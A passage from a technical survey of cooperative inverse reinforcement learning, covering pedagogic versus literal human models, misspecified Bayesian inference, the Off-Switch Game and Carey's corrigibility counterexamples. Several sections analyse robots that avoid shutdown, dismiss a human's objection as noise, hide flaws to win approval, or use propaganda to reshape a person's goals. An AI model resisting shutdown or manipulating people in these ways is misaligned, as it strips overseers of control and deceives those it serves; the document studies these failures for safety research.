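Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because the robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. If she always takes the better move, only a person who wants the wide shape starts at the side. A pragmatic robot that sees a side block therefore becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, even if it initially gave that a probability of 0.2 or lower.

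The robot can be certain only if she chooses perfectly. If her β is 3, someone who wants the tall shape still starts at the side about 21 per cent of the time, and a side block raises the robot's belief in the wide shape only to 0.53. The certainty also depends on the literal robot she imagines making some errors. If that robot never erred, it would build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either move and her choice would not show which shape she wants.

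Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not lower the reward. Their result does not clearly cover the kitchen solution in which she wastes a move by waiting, or games with more goals than distinguishable actions.

### Which mistake costs more?

A designer usually does not know whether the user will deliberately teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to wrongly assume that the user is teaching or to wrongly assume that they are not. They answered with a proof that covers any game in which both players receive the same payoff.

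Let U(human, robot) be that payoff. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. Each of these definitions gives one line:

- U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human.
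- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic human improves on the literal one when she faces the literal robot.
- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

The two mismatched pairs are second and last in this ranking. The human and robot therefore do at least as well when the robot mistakes a teacher for a literal human as when it mistakes a literal human for a teacher. This holds even if the human is not rational, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot by teaching than by not teaching.

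A person may choose actions expecting the robot to consider why they chose them, and a robot that reads those actions literally may miss what they signal. In the simulations of *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), language learners that didn't model the speaker's reasoning struggled to learn from pragmatic speakers.

We can use the block game to compare the two papers. Suppose b = 0.2, the human chooses perfectly, and the robot's initial belief is accurate, so one person in five wants the wide shape.

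| Pair | Payoff if she wants wide | Payoff if she wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Either human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages match the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved. The loss in the last row comes from literal humans who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The pragmatic robot takes that first move as a request for the wide shape and adds another side block.

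The table also supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply to that proof, which is that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong. In this game the pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, so her own block decides the shape. The literal robot always does the opposite of what she did, which always makes the shape tall. A person who wants the wide shape gets it from the pragmatic robot whether or not she means to teach. But this control is of little use to someone who wants the tall shape and does not know that a side block will give her the wide one. She might learn this after a few rounds, but neither paper tested people in the game.

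The two proven results are compatible. A pragmatic robot can help a person reach a rare goal that she could not reach with a literal robot, but it does worse on average when people are doing the task without trying to teach. The ranking alone doesn't settle which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach. In this example, each matched pair earns 0.4 more than its human would earn with the other robot, so the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of users teach.

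Whether the robot should read actions as teaching also depends on whether its initial belief is right. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the user wants the wide shape, but half of all users want it. The literal robot earns 1.0 on average, and the pragmatic robot earns 1.5 even with literal humans. The third line of the proof no longer applies, because a robot with a wrong initial belief is not giving its best response to anyone. The case for pragmatic reading is strongest when the robot is confident about the wrong goal and the person needs to correct its belief.

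### What happens when people try to teach

The proof concerns idealised players, and real teachers may not resemble the pedagogic model. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports data that can test this. In one experiment, sixty people moved through grids containing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants simply played. The researchers told the other half that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

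The people who just played took efficient routes. Those teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal human, learned better from the teaching paths.

However, people did not always teach as the model predicted. In a separate experiment with three possible goals on a grid, the model predicted no difference between teaching and doing when the goal was in the lower right corner. But teachers swerved on the way there more often than people who were just doing the task, perhaps to signal that they were heading for it directly.

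Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile paths to measure how often a literal and a pragmatic robot would pick the true reward function out of the eight. The pragmatic robot assumes that a person receives a bonus, on top of her points, whenever her move raises a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the proof predicts.

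Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one even with human teachers. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly. The pragmatic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that people didn't teach the way the model assumed.

Milli and Dragan illustrate the risk with a path that can cross grass or keep to the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot raises its belief that grass is forbidden to 2/3. The pragmatic robot raises it to 1, because it assumes the person would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If grass is allowed and the person just didn't think to demonstrate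 it, the pragmatic robot is now wrongly certain that it is forbidden.

They suspected that some of the teachers were behaving literally, at least part of the time, because the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them. When they simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the mix explains only part of the result. They did not identify what else the teachers did differently.

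These data have two limitations. The teachers believed that a person would learn from them, and people may teach robots differently. The teachers also didn't interact with the learner, so they could not see a misunderstanding and try again. The block game doesn't allow a second try either, but the kitchen games do, and supporters of pragmatic reading say its main benefit is that the person can correct the robot.

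### Predicting people is not the same as inferring their goals

A more accurate model of how people teach does not necessarily help the robot infer the reward function. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each action is literal or pedagogic with some probability. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring the reward function.

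They then proved that a model can predict actions better and infer goals worse. Their example has two goals, which the robot considers equally likely, and three actions. Three people have goal A, and six have goal B. The two models agree about people with goal A (2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the three actions) and differ about people with goal B:

| Goal B | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
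| What the six people did | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that model 2 does. Only action 2 leaves the goal uncertain, because each of the other two actions identifies it. One person with goal A and two people with goal B took action 2. Under model 1, action 2 is equally likely for both goals, so the robot assigns each goal a probability of 1/2, and the joint probability it gives to all nine true goals is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under model 2, the robot assigns B a probability of 2/3 after action 2, so the joint probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148.

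The example relies on the robot's wrong initial belief that goals A and B are equally common. Goal B is twice as common among these people, and model 2's error happens to offset the robot's. If the robot started with probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. With the right initial belief, no model beats the true one on average.

Of two imperfect human models, the one that predicts actions less accurately can be better at inferring preferences, even when the initial belief plays no part in the difference. One model of a cook might poorly predict which knife she picks up, which has nothing to do with the dish, but accurately predict when she reaches for tomatoes. Another might be accurate about the knives but not the tomatoes. The second could predict more of her actions, yet the first would be the better guide to what she wants for lunch. Accuracy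 still has value, though. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human instead, by building robots that people find easier to teach. The kitchen results in the crossed table support this, since success there depended mostly on whether the human taught. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot indicate the next action it predicts is correct, so that the teacher can see what it has learned. They tested this with a virtual character and with a physical robot that used its gaze, and found that the feedback could improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do.

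## What does the robot come to believe when its human model is wrong?

If a robot with a wrong human model misreads one walk on the pavement, further observation may not correct the mistake and can make the robot more and more certain of a goal the human does not have. This happens because the robot settles on the goal that best predicts her behaviour under its own model.

### How the belief settles

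Suppose the robot compares two goals, A and B, while the human chooses many times in the same situation. Each time she takes an action a, Bayes' rule adds log P(a | A) − log P(a | B) to the log-odds of A against B. Over many choices, the average amount added approaches its expected value, which depends on how often she actually takes each action.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a convenient way to write that value. For each goal θ, it measures how far the predicted probabilities are from her real ones:

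D(θ) = Σ P_true(a) · log(P_true(a) / P(a | θ)),

where the sum runs over her actions. D is zero if the predictions match her real frequencies and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The average addition to the log-odds is D(B) − D(A), so after n choices

odds of A against B ≈ initial odds × exp(n · (D(B) − D(A))).

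The robot comes to believe in the goal with the smaller divergence, however small the difference, as long as it did not rule that goal out at the start. If the human model is correct, the true goal has a divergence of zero, and no other goal can have a smaller one. If the model is wrong, another goal may have a smaller divergence, in which case the robot's belief in the true goal shrinks exponentially.

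This is a classical result in statistics. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to a particular set of one or more parameters. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, analysed methods that pick the single best-fitting parameter, and these also approach the parameter with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to much larger families of models and worked out how fast the belief concentrates.

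Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the smallest divergence is finite. The second condition fails if every goal gives zero probability to something the human does, as happened to the earlier robot that had to divide zero by zero. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which concentration needs further assumptions. The argument above is enough for a robot that has a short list of goals and observes repeated choices in one situation.

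### An illustration with fruit and cake

In an example with invented numbers, a human picks a snack every day. She wants fruit, but when cake is at eye level she takes the cake 60 per cent of the time. The robot assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that the snack she wants is worth 1 more to her than the other. Its model leaves out the height of the shelf.

Under this model, someone who wants cake takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and someone who wants fruit takes cake with probability 0.27. Each cake she takes adds 1 nat to the log-odds that she wants cake, and each piece of fruit subtracts 1. She takes cake 60 per cent of the time, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 nats per choice. After 50 typical choices (30 cakes and 20 pieces of fruit), they have risen by 10 nats, and a robot that started undecided puts the odds that she wants cake at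 about 22,000 to 1. A robot that started out 99.9 per cent sure that she wants fruit would reach even odds after about 35 choices.

When cake is at eye level, people who want fruit actually take cake 60 per cent of the time, and people who want cake take it 90 per cent of the time. If the robot uses these true probabilities, the same 50 choices favour fruit by an average of 0.31 nats each, and the odds reach about 5.7 million to 1 for fruit. Taking cake 60 per cent of the time is evidence against wanting cake, because someone who wanted it would have taken it more often.

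If the robot estimates β instead of fixing it at 1, it still wrongly concludes that the human wants cake, but it needs about 500 choices instead of 50 to become as confident. For "wants cake", β = 0.405 predicts the 60 per cent exactly. For "wants fruit", no value of β predicts more than 50 per cent cake, so the best fit is β = 0, which means random choice. When each goal uses its best β, "wants cake" fits the choices better by 0.02 nats per choice.

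| Human model | Goal | Predicted share of cake | Divergence from the real 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Cake | 73% | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | Fruit | 27% | 0.24 |
| True probabilities | Cake | 90% | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | Fruit | 60% | 0 |
| Fitted β (0.405) | Cake | 60% | 0 |
| Fitted β (0) | Fruit | 50% | 0.02 |

Fitting β also hides the problem. A robot that keeps β at 1 expects a cake-lover to take cake 73 per cent of the time, but she takes it 60 per cent of the time. Over 50 choices, that gap is about two standard deviations and could be chance. Over 200, it is more than four, and a designer who checked the predictions would see that something was wrong. With β fitted at 0.405, the designer would find nothing wrong, because the wrong goal predicts how often she takes cake as accurately as the true model does.

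### When a wrong model is harmless, and when it is not

A wrong human model does not always lead to a wrong goal. If the human took the eye-level cake only 40 per cent of the time, the robot with β = 1 would still mispredict her, because it expects someone who wants fruit to take the cake 27 per cent of the time. But it would gain 0.2 nats of evidence for fruit per choice on average, and so end up with the right goal. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for regression, where a statistician estimates a curve from scattered points. Under suitable conditions, a statistician who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors still finds the right curve. The shelf does more damage than non-normal errors do in that case, because it consistently pushes her choices towards one snack.

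The robot's belief may also never settle. If she takes cake exactly half the time, both goals have the same divergence under β = 1, and the robot's log-odds rise or fall by 1 at random after each choice. After 10,000 choices, there is a 96 per cent chance that the robot is more than 99 per cent sure of one goal, and it is equally likely to be either. If it keeps watching, it will keep switching from one goal to the other. Berk gave an example of such a failure to converge, which cannot happen under his conditions when the model is correct.

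The robot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) implies that this can hold even when the robot's estimate converges to the right value. Suppose a robot estimates how much sugar a person likes from the amounts she takes. It assumes that these amounts vary around her preference with a standard deviation of 1 gram, but the true standard deviation is 3 grams. Its estimate still approaches her preference, but the interval to which it assigns 95 per cent probability is three times too narrow and would contain her preference only about 49 per cent of the time.

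Small errors in the human model particularly affect what the robot infers about long-term goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

Suppose this wrong goal gives probability 0.99 to her behaviour on each of the first 99 days and 0.01 to her behaviour on the last. A model with the right goal fits better only if it gives her actual behaviour an average daily probability above about 0.946. If it assigns slightly too much probability to her taking a day off, the small penalties over 100 days add up to more than the wrong goal's one large penalty on the last day.

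Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a system with the right goal could also predict finer details, such as how she works as the deadline approaches. That would help if the system modelled those details well. They reply that simpler models sometimes predict better than models of the underlying mechanism, citing language models that ignored grammatical structure but outperformed those built around it.

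### When the robot stocks the shelf

So far the robot has only watched. In CIRL it also acts, and its actions can change what the human does next. Suppose the robot stocks the shelf each morning and puts the snack it thinks she wants at eye level. She still takes cake 60 per cent of the time when it is at eye level, but only 10 per cent of the time when fruit is there instead.

If the robot believes that she wants cake, it puts cake at eye level and gains an average of 0.2 nats of evidence a day for cake. If it believes that she wants fruit, it puts fruit there and gains an average of 0.8 nats a day for fruit. Each belief leads the robot to create the conditions that support it. A robot that starts undecided, and tosses a coin whenever it is undecided, ends up permanently convinced that she wants cake about one time in six. If it starts out 88 per cent sure that she wants cake, this happens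 63 per cent of the time. Two identical robots can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person with the same preferences.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, provide a general account of such situations. Their agents learn from the consequences of their own actions, using a model that may not include the truth. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player that meets two conditions:

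- the strategy is optimal given the player's belief;
- the belief gives positive probability only to parameters with the smallest divergence from the data that the players' strategies produce.

When the robot sometimes puts cake at eye level and sometimes fruit, the divergence is an average over the two arrangements, weighted by how often it uses each. The snack example has three equilibria. In two of them, the robot settles on a belief that the person prefers one snack, cake or fruit, and always puts that snack at eye level. In the third, it puts cake there on 80 per cent of days. She then takes cake half the time, so both goals fit her choices equally well and the robot can remain undecided, though a small shift in either direction would end this balance.

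In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal given her belief, and the belief must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium keeps the first condition but requires the belief only to be the best fit available. They prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to one of these. They assume that players see their own payoffs, which a CIRL robot does not, but an appendix covers players who don't.

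Economists knew that agents can keep false beliefs because they never try the action that would correct them. The usual remedy is to experiment, but that may not be enough if the model is wrong. Suppose the robot that believes she prefers cake puts fruit at eye level one day in ten. It gains 0.2 nats of evidence for cake on each of the other nine days and loses 0.8 on the tenth, so it still gains 0.1 nats a day on average. It would have to display fruit more than one day in five for the evidence to count against cake overall. A robot whose model allowed for shelf height could use those days to separate her habits from her preferences, but this robot only adds her choices to its counts of cake and fruit.

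A wrong model can also stop behaviour from settling on one action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes demand falls in a straight line but considers only lines too flat to pass through both points.

If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so she wants to switch to 10. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts that 2 would earn more, so she wants to switch back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The snack robot would face a similar problem with a person who avoids whatever someone puts in front of her.

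### Why a confident robot has little reason to ask

A person who sees the robot doing the wrong thing can tell it to stop. Whether the robot gives her that chance depends on what it believes about her goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this in a game with one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it does not know U. It has three options:

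- act immediately, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (earning U) or switches the robot off (earning 0).

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

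Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, so a robot that expects a rational human never does better by disabling its switch. The advantage is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

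The advantage of asking can still be small. Suppose the robot assigns 99 per cent probability to a gain of 1 and 1 per cent to a loss of 10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Asking first has an expected value of 0.99, which is only 0.1 more. If interrupting the human reduces the value by more than 0.1, the robot will act without asking.

A wrong human model can leave the snack robot with almost no reason to ask what someone wants. Suppose the robot is about to place a large order for cake, which is worth 1 to someone who wants cake and −10 to someone who wants fruit. At the start it considers both goals equally likely, and asking is worth 0.5 more than its best alternative, which is to order nothing. After 50 choices, it puts the odds at 22,000 to 1 in favor of cake, and asking is worth less than 0.0005. But the person actually wants fruit, so the order will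 be worth −10 to her, and asking would have prevented it.

Her objection might not persuade the robot either. If the robot still assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it expects her to stop even a good order 27 per cent of the time, and to stop one worth −10 almost certainly. Her objection therefore multiplies the odds of fruit by only about 3.7, and the robot still puts the odds of cake at roughly 5,900 to 1. Given a choice, it would treat her objection as a slip and place the order.

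If the robot expects the human to make mistakes, asking her can even look harmful. In the earlier example, with a 99 per cent chance of a gain of 1 and β = 1, asking is worth about 0.72 and acting is worth 0.89. Asking becomes the better choice only when β is above about 2.2, where she wrongly blocks fewer than roughly one good action in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that acting without asking is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

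For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, they derive a formula that separates the two effects:

Δ = (variance of the belief) × (average slope of her response) − |mean of the belief| × P(she overrides the robot).

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her increases. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she pressed the switch at random. The robot has reason to wait only when its uncertainty and her good judgement together outweigh that loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

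A designer could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when the variance of its belief matches what correct Bayesian updating would give. Uncertainty beyond that makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The researchers advise representing uncertainty accurately, but the snack robot can't do that by following Bayes' rule, since Bayes' rule made it so confident.

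### Carey's counterexamples

*The Off-Switch Game* left the effects of misspecification for future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied these effects in a set of small games, asking whether a robot that learns values would be corrigible if its code contained an error. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, and in particular if it shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent the order.

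In the first game, a human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. The other action earns 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the first action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and 54 when θ is 1. The robot doesn't consider that it might have this error.

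A faulty robot always takes the first action, because it expects that action to yield at least 2 whatever θ is. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. She gets at most 2 in each of the other cases, so the average is negative whatever she recommends.

Adding a shutdown option does not help. The robot believes that carrying on is better than stopping whether θ is 0 or 1, so no belief about θ could make it stop. The human's order to shut down doesn't change its belief about θ either. Carey's robot assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends one at random. Under the faulty reward function, shutting down is never the best action, so the robot treats the order as a random recommendation, which is equally likely for both values of θ.

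Carey then changed how shutdown works:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action first and shutdown next. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.
- If the faulty robot can avoid the states in which she can give that order, it does so, and the loss of 50 returns.
- If the programmers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it no longer avoids those states, but a working robot also shuts down and produces nothing.
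- If they instead pay the robot as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, the result depends on tiny incentives. The robot allows shutdown if avoiding it has a small cost and avoids it if that brings a small benefit.

The errors in these games are in the reward function, not the human model, and Carey notes that a wrong initial belief could cause the same problems. But a robot usually uses the reward function to work out how likely each human action is, so an error there also gives it false expectations about the human's behaviour. Like the snack robot, Carey's faulty robot can explain the human's objection as noise.

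Carey also criticised a safeguard proposed by Milli and others, in which the robot follows the human's recommendations for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always recommends the good one, so the robot's predictions are perfectly accurate. After the trial, it performs the bad one forever. The snack robot with a fitted β could pass a similar test, because it correctly predicts that she will take cake 60 per cent of the time.

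### How serious is the objection?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement about this kind of deference, which Milli and others argued is a feature and Carey argued is a bug. Milli and others proved that a robot with the correct belief about θ does at least as well on average when it departs from the human's recommendations as when it follows them, so blind obedience would waste what it has learned. Carey accepts the theorem but objects that it assumes the robot's belief is correct, when a shutdown button is supposed to protect against that belief being wrong.

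The essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* agrees that misspecification is a real problem but replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. That is a reasonable answer to a sign error, which careful testing might catch, but it is less convincing for errors in the human model. Nobody has a complete model of how people choose, so even a bug-free robot will use one that is partly wrong.

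Carey's numbers are also extreme. The games have only two values of θ, and the loss is 50 while the maximum gain is 2, so rare faults determine the result. The games are proof that the guarantee can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it would fail in practice. The same is true of the snack example, where the robot gets her goal wrong only if the shelf pushes her past 50 per cent.

*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. The agent must be able to tell from its own observations what the human values, and it must control whether it shuts down. The human must not ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent must know what the human has observed. The snack robot fails the first condition, though its near-certainty would make it appear to pass.

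Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. It should override the rest of the system, and a robot with the wrong reward function, initial belief or list of actions should still have no incentive to remove it. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework but did not build one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for corrigibility across a broad class of environments. Nayebi instead proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deference to the human, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and limiting side effects all come before the task. In such a system, a mistaken belief about the task could not outweigh an order to stop. But the ranking does not correct the belief, so a robot that wrongly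 thought the human wanted cake would keep serving it until she objected.

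## Which features of human behaviour get mistaken for goals?

The snack robot mistook a habit for a preference because its human model left out the height of the shelf. Other omissions cause the same kind of error. The robot infers whichever goal best predicts the human's actions, so when those actions follow a pattern that its model does not explain, it may attribute the pattern to a goal.

In 2016, participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, looked for ways CIRL could fail even if the robot had a correct model of the world and gave the right reward function some initial probability. They discussed three cases, involving circular preferences, an unsolvable puzzle and a house with hidden flaws.

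### Preferences that depend on the menu

People sometimes have circular preferences, for example between risky gambles. Offered two options at a time, the human in this case picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. The robot decides which options to show her, and showing all three costs 1. It considers two goals equally likely:

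| Goal | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| θ₁ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If the robot assumes that she takes the best option on offer, it expects to earn 10 under either goal by showing B and C, 9 by showing all three, and 7.5 on average by pairing A with B or C. So it shows B and C, she takes B, and it concludes that her goal is θ₀.

Any other menu would have favoured θ₁. The table shows this for a robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.2, which is low because the rewards here are large.

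| Menu | What she takes | Effect on the robot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | Odds of θ₀ rise 2.7 times |
| A and B | A | Odds of θ₁ rise 2.3 times |
| A and C | C | Odds of θ₁ rise 1.2 times |
| A, B and C | Usually C or B | Odds of θ₁ rise about 1.2 times per choice on average |

Neither goal is right, because no reward function can represent cyclic preferences among three options. The colloquium participants wanted the robot to stay uncertain in such a case and keep looking for better evidence. Instead, the robot picks the menu that looks best under its assumption and learns a goal that her other choices would contradict.

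### Things she cannot do or see

In the puzzle case, the human wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot could solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution adds 10 to the reward if she wants it and that giving a hint subtracts 1. A robot that assumes optimal play expects her to solve the puzzle unaided if she wants to, so it doesn't give her a hint. When she gives up, it concludes that she never wanted the solution. It then has even less reason to offer a hint, so it never sees what she would do with one.

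In the last case, the robot builds a house, and the human either approves it or has it torn down. The robot builds a flawless house 80 per cent of the time, but it can hide flaws every time. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any house she tears down is worth 0. The robot doesn't know how she feels about manipulation. Under θ₀, a house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to her if she approves it. Under θ₁, she loves manipulation, and approving such a house is worth 11.

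Building openly earns 8 on average, because she rejects the one house in five that has flaws. In a CIRL game, both players see the full state of the world, so an optimal human would know about hidden flaws too. Under θ₀ she would reject the flawed houses, and hiding flaws would earn the same 8. Under θ₁ she would approve every house, and hiding flaws would earn 11, so the robot hides them.

But a real person can't see the flaws, so she approves every house. The first time she approves a flawed one, the robot becomes certain that she likes manipulation. If θ₀ is true, the robot's houses are now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average.

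In this calculation she loses 100 only on flawed houses, but the original statement of the payoffs is unclear on this point. If she lost 100 on every manipulatively built house she approved, flawed or not, the robot would choose manipulation only if it started out more than 73 per cent sure that she liked it.

### Does the robot have to assume optimal play?

The colloquium participants argued that all three failures occur because a CIRL robot interprets the human's actions as optimal play, even when its own model of the world shows that she plays differently. They accepted that the robot can cope with slight biases or random noise, but not with other kinds of irrationality.

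This is true of a robot that follows its half of the jointly optimal pair of policies. That pair specifies what the human does under each θ, and the robot updates its belief as though she acts that way. But the game doesn't specify a human policy, so a designer can instead give the robot an accurate model of how this person acts under each goal and have it play a best response to that model. This changes the results in the three cases.

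| Case | Robot that assumes optimal play | Robot with an accurate human model |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Becomes certain of θ₀ | Keeps both goals at 1/2 |
| Puzzle | Withholds the hint and decides she doesn't want the solution | Gives the hint if it thinks the chance that she wants the solution is above 10% |
| House | Hides flaws and decides she likes it | Builds openly unless it is already 87% sure that she likes manipulation |

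The accurate model works because it gives the misleading action the same probability under both goals. Someone who can't see the flaws approves the house whether or not she minds manipulation, so her approval doesn't change the robot's belief. Similarly, without a hint, she gives up on the puzzle whether or not she wants to solve it.

The criticism still applies to a plausible way of building such robots. A comment in the online discussion *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes a designer who writes a CIRL game that models the real world well but assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, computes its optimal policy, and deploys that policy in the real world. The policy depends on the Boltzmann assumption, whatever else the robot knows about people.

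An accurate model can also leave the robot with nothing to learn from. In the menu case it stays undecided forever, and in the house case it has to find out what she thinks of manipulation some other way, such as by showing her the flaws and asking.

### When the robot can change what she wants

In the house case, the robot manipulates what the human sees. It might also be able to change what she pursues. Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot that can start with a manipulative move, such as trickery, drugs or effective propaganda. From then on, the human pursues one goal if the robot made that move and another if it didn't.

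Suppose the human wants to learn the piano, and the robot can get a reward of 4 by helping her (the numbers here are invented). With propaganda, the robot could make her want to watch television all day, which is easier to provide and would give it a reward of 9. Her policy is then to watch television if the robot used propaganda and to learn the piano if it did not. Armstrong considers how the robot could interpret this policy.

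The robot could treat the human as partly irrational, with one true goal that propaganda distorts. But her behaviour alone does not show which part is the goal and which is the distortion, so the designer would have to add an assumption to separate them. If the robot could already recognise every manipulative action, there would be no problem to solve.

The robot could also take her behaviour at face value in both cases. No θ in an ordinary CIRL game fits the compound policy, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions, not on the robot's first move. In practice, the robot would then choose her reward with that move, and it has an incentive to choose the one that is easier to satisfy.

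A designer could allow rewards that depend on the whole history. Then "television after propaganda, piano otherwise" counts as a single goal, and the robot is formally just learning about it. Armstrong objects that the human doesn't have this compound goal, that the robot still picks whichever branch it expects to yield more reward, and that the comparison between the branches is arbitrary, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. If the robot triples the value of the piano, helping her practise is worth 12 and beats television, yet a perfectly rational human would act the same in each branch as before. Her behaviour therefore can't determine the scale, which has to come from the robot's initial belief.

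Armstrong suggests that if the robot could identify a goal as compound, the designer could scale its branches so that the robot had no incentive to favour either. But any plain goal can be rewritten as a compound of others, so being compound is not a natural property that a robot could look for. A preference for simple goals might help, but it could also backfire. Someone who has been forced to take heroin may look like an opioid maximiser, which is a much simpler description than any account of what people really want.

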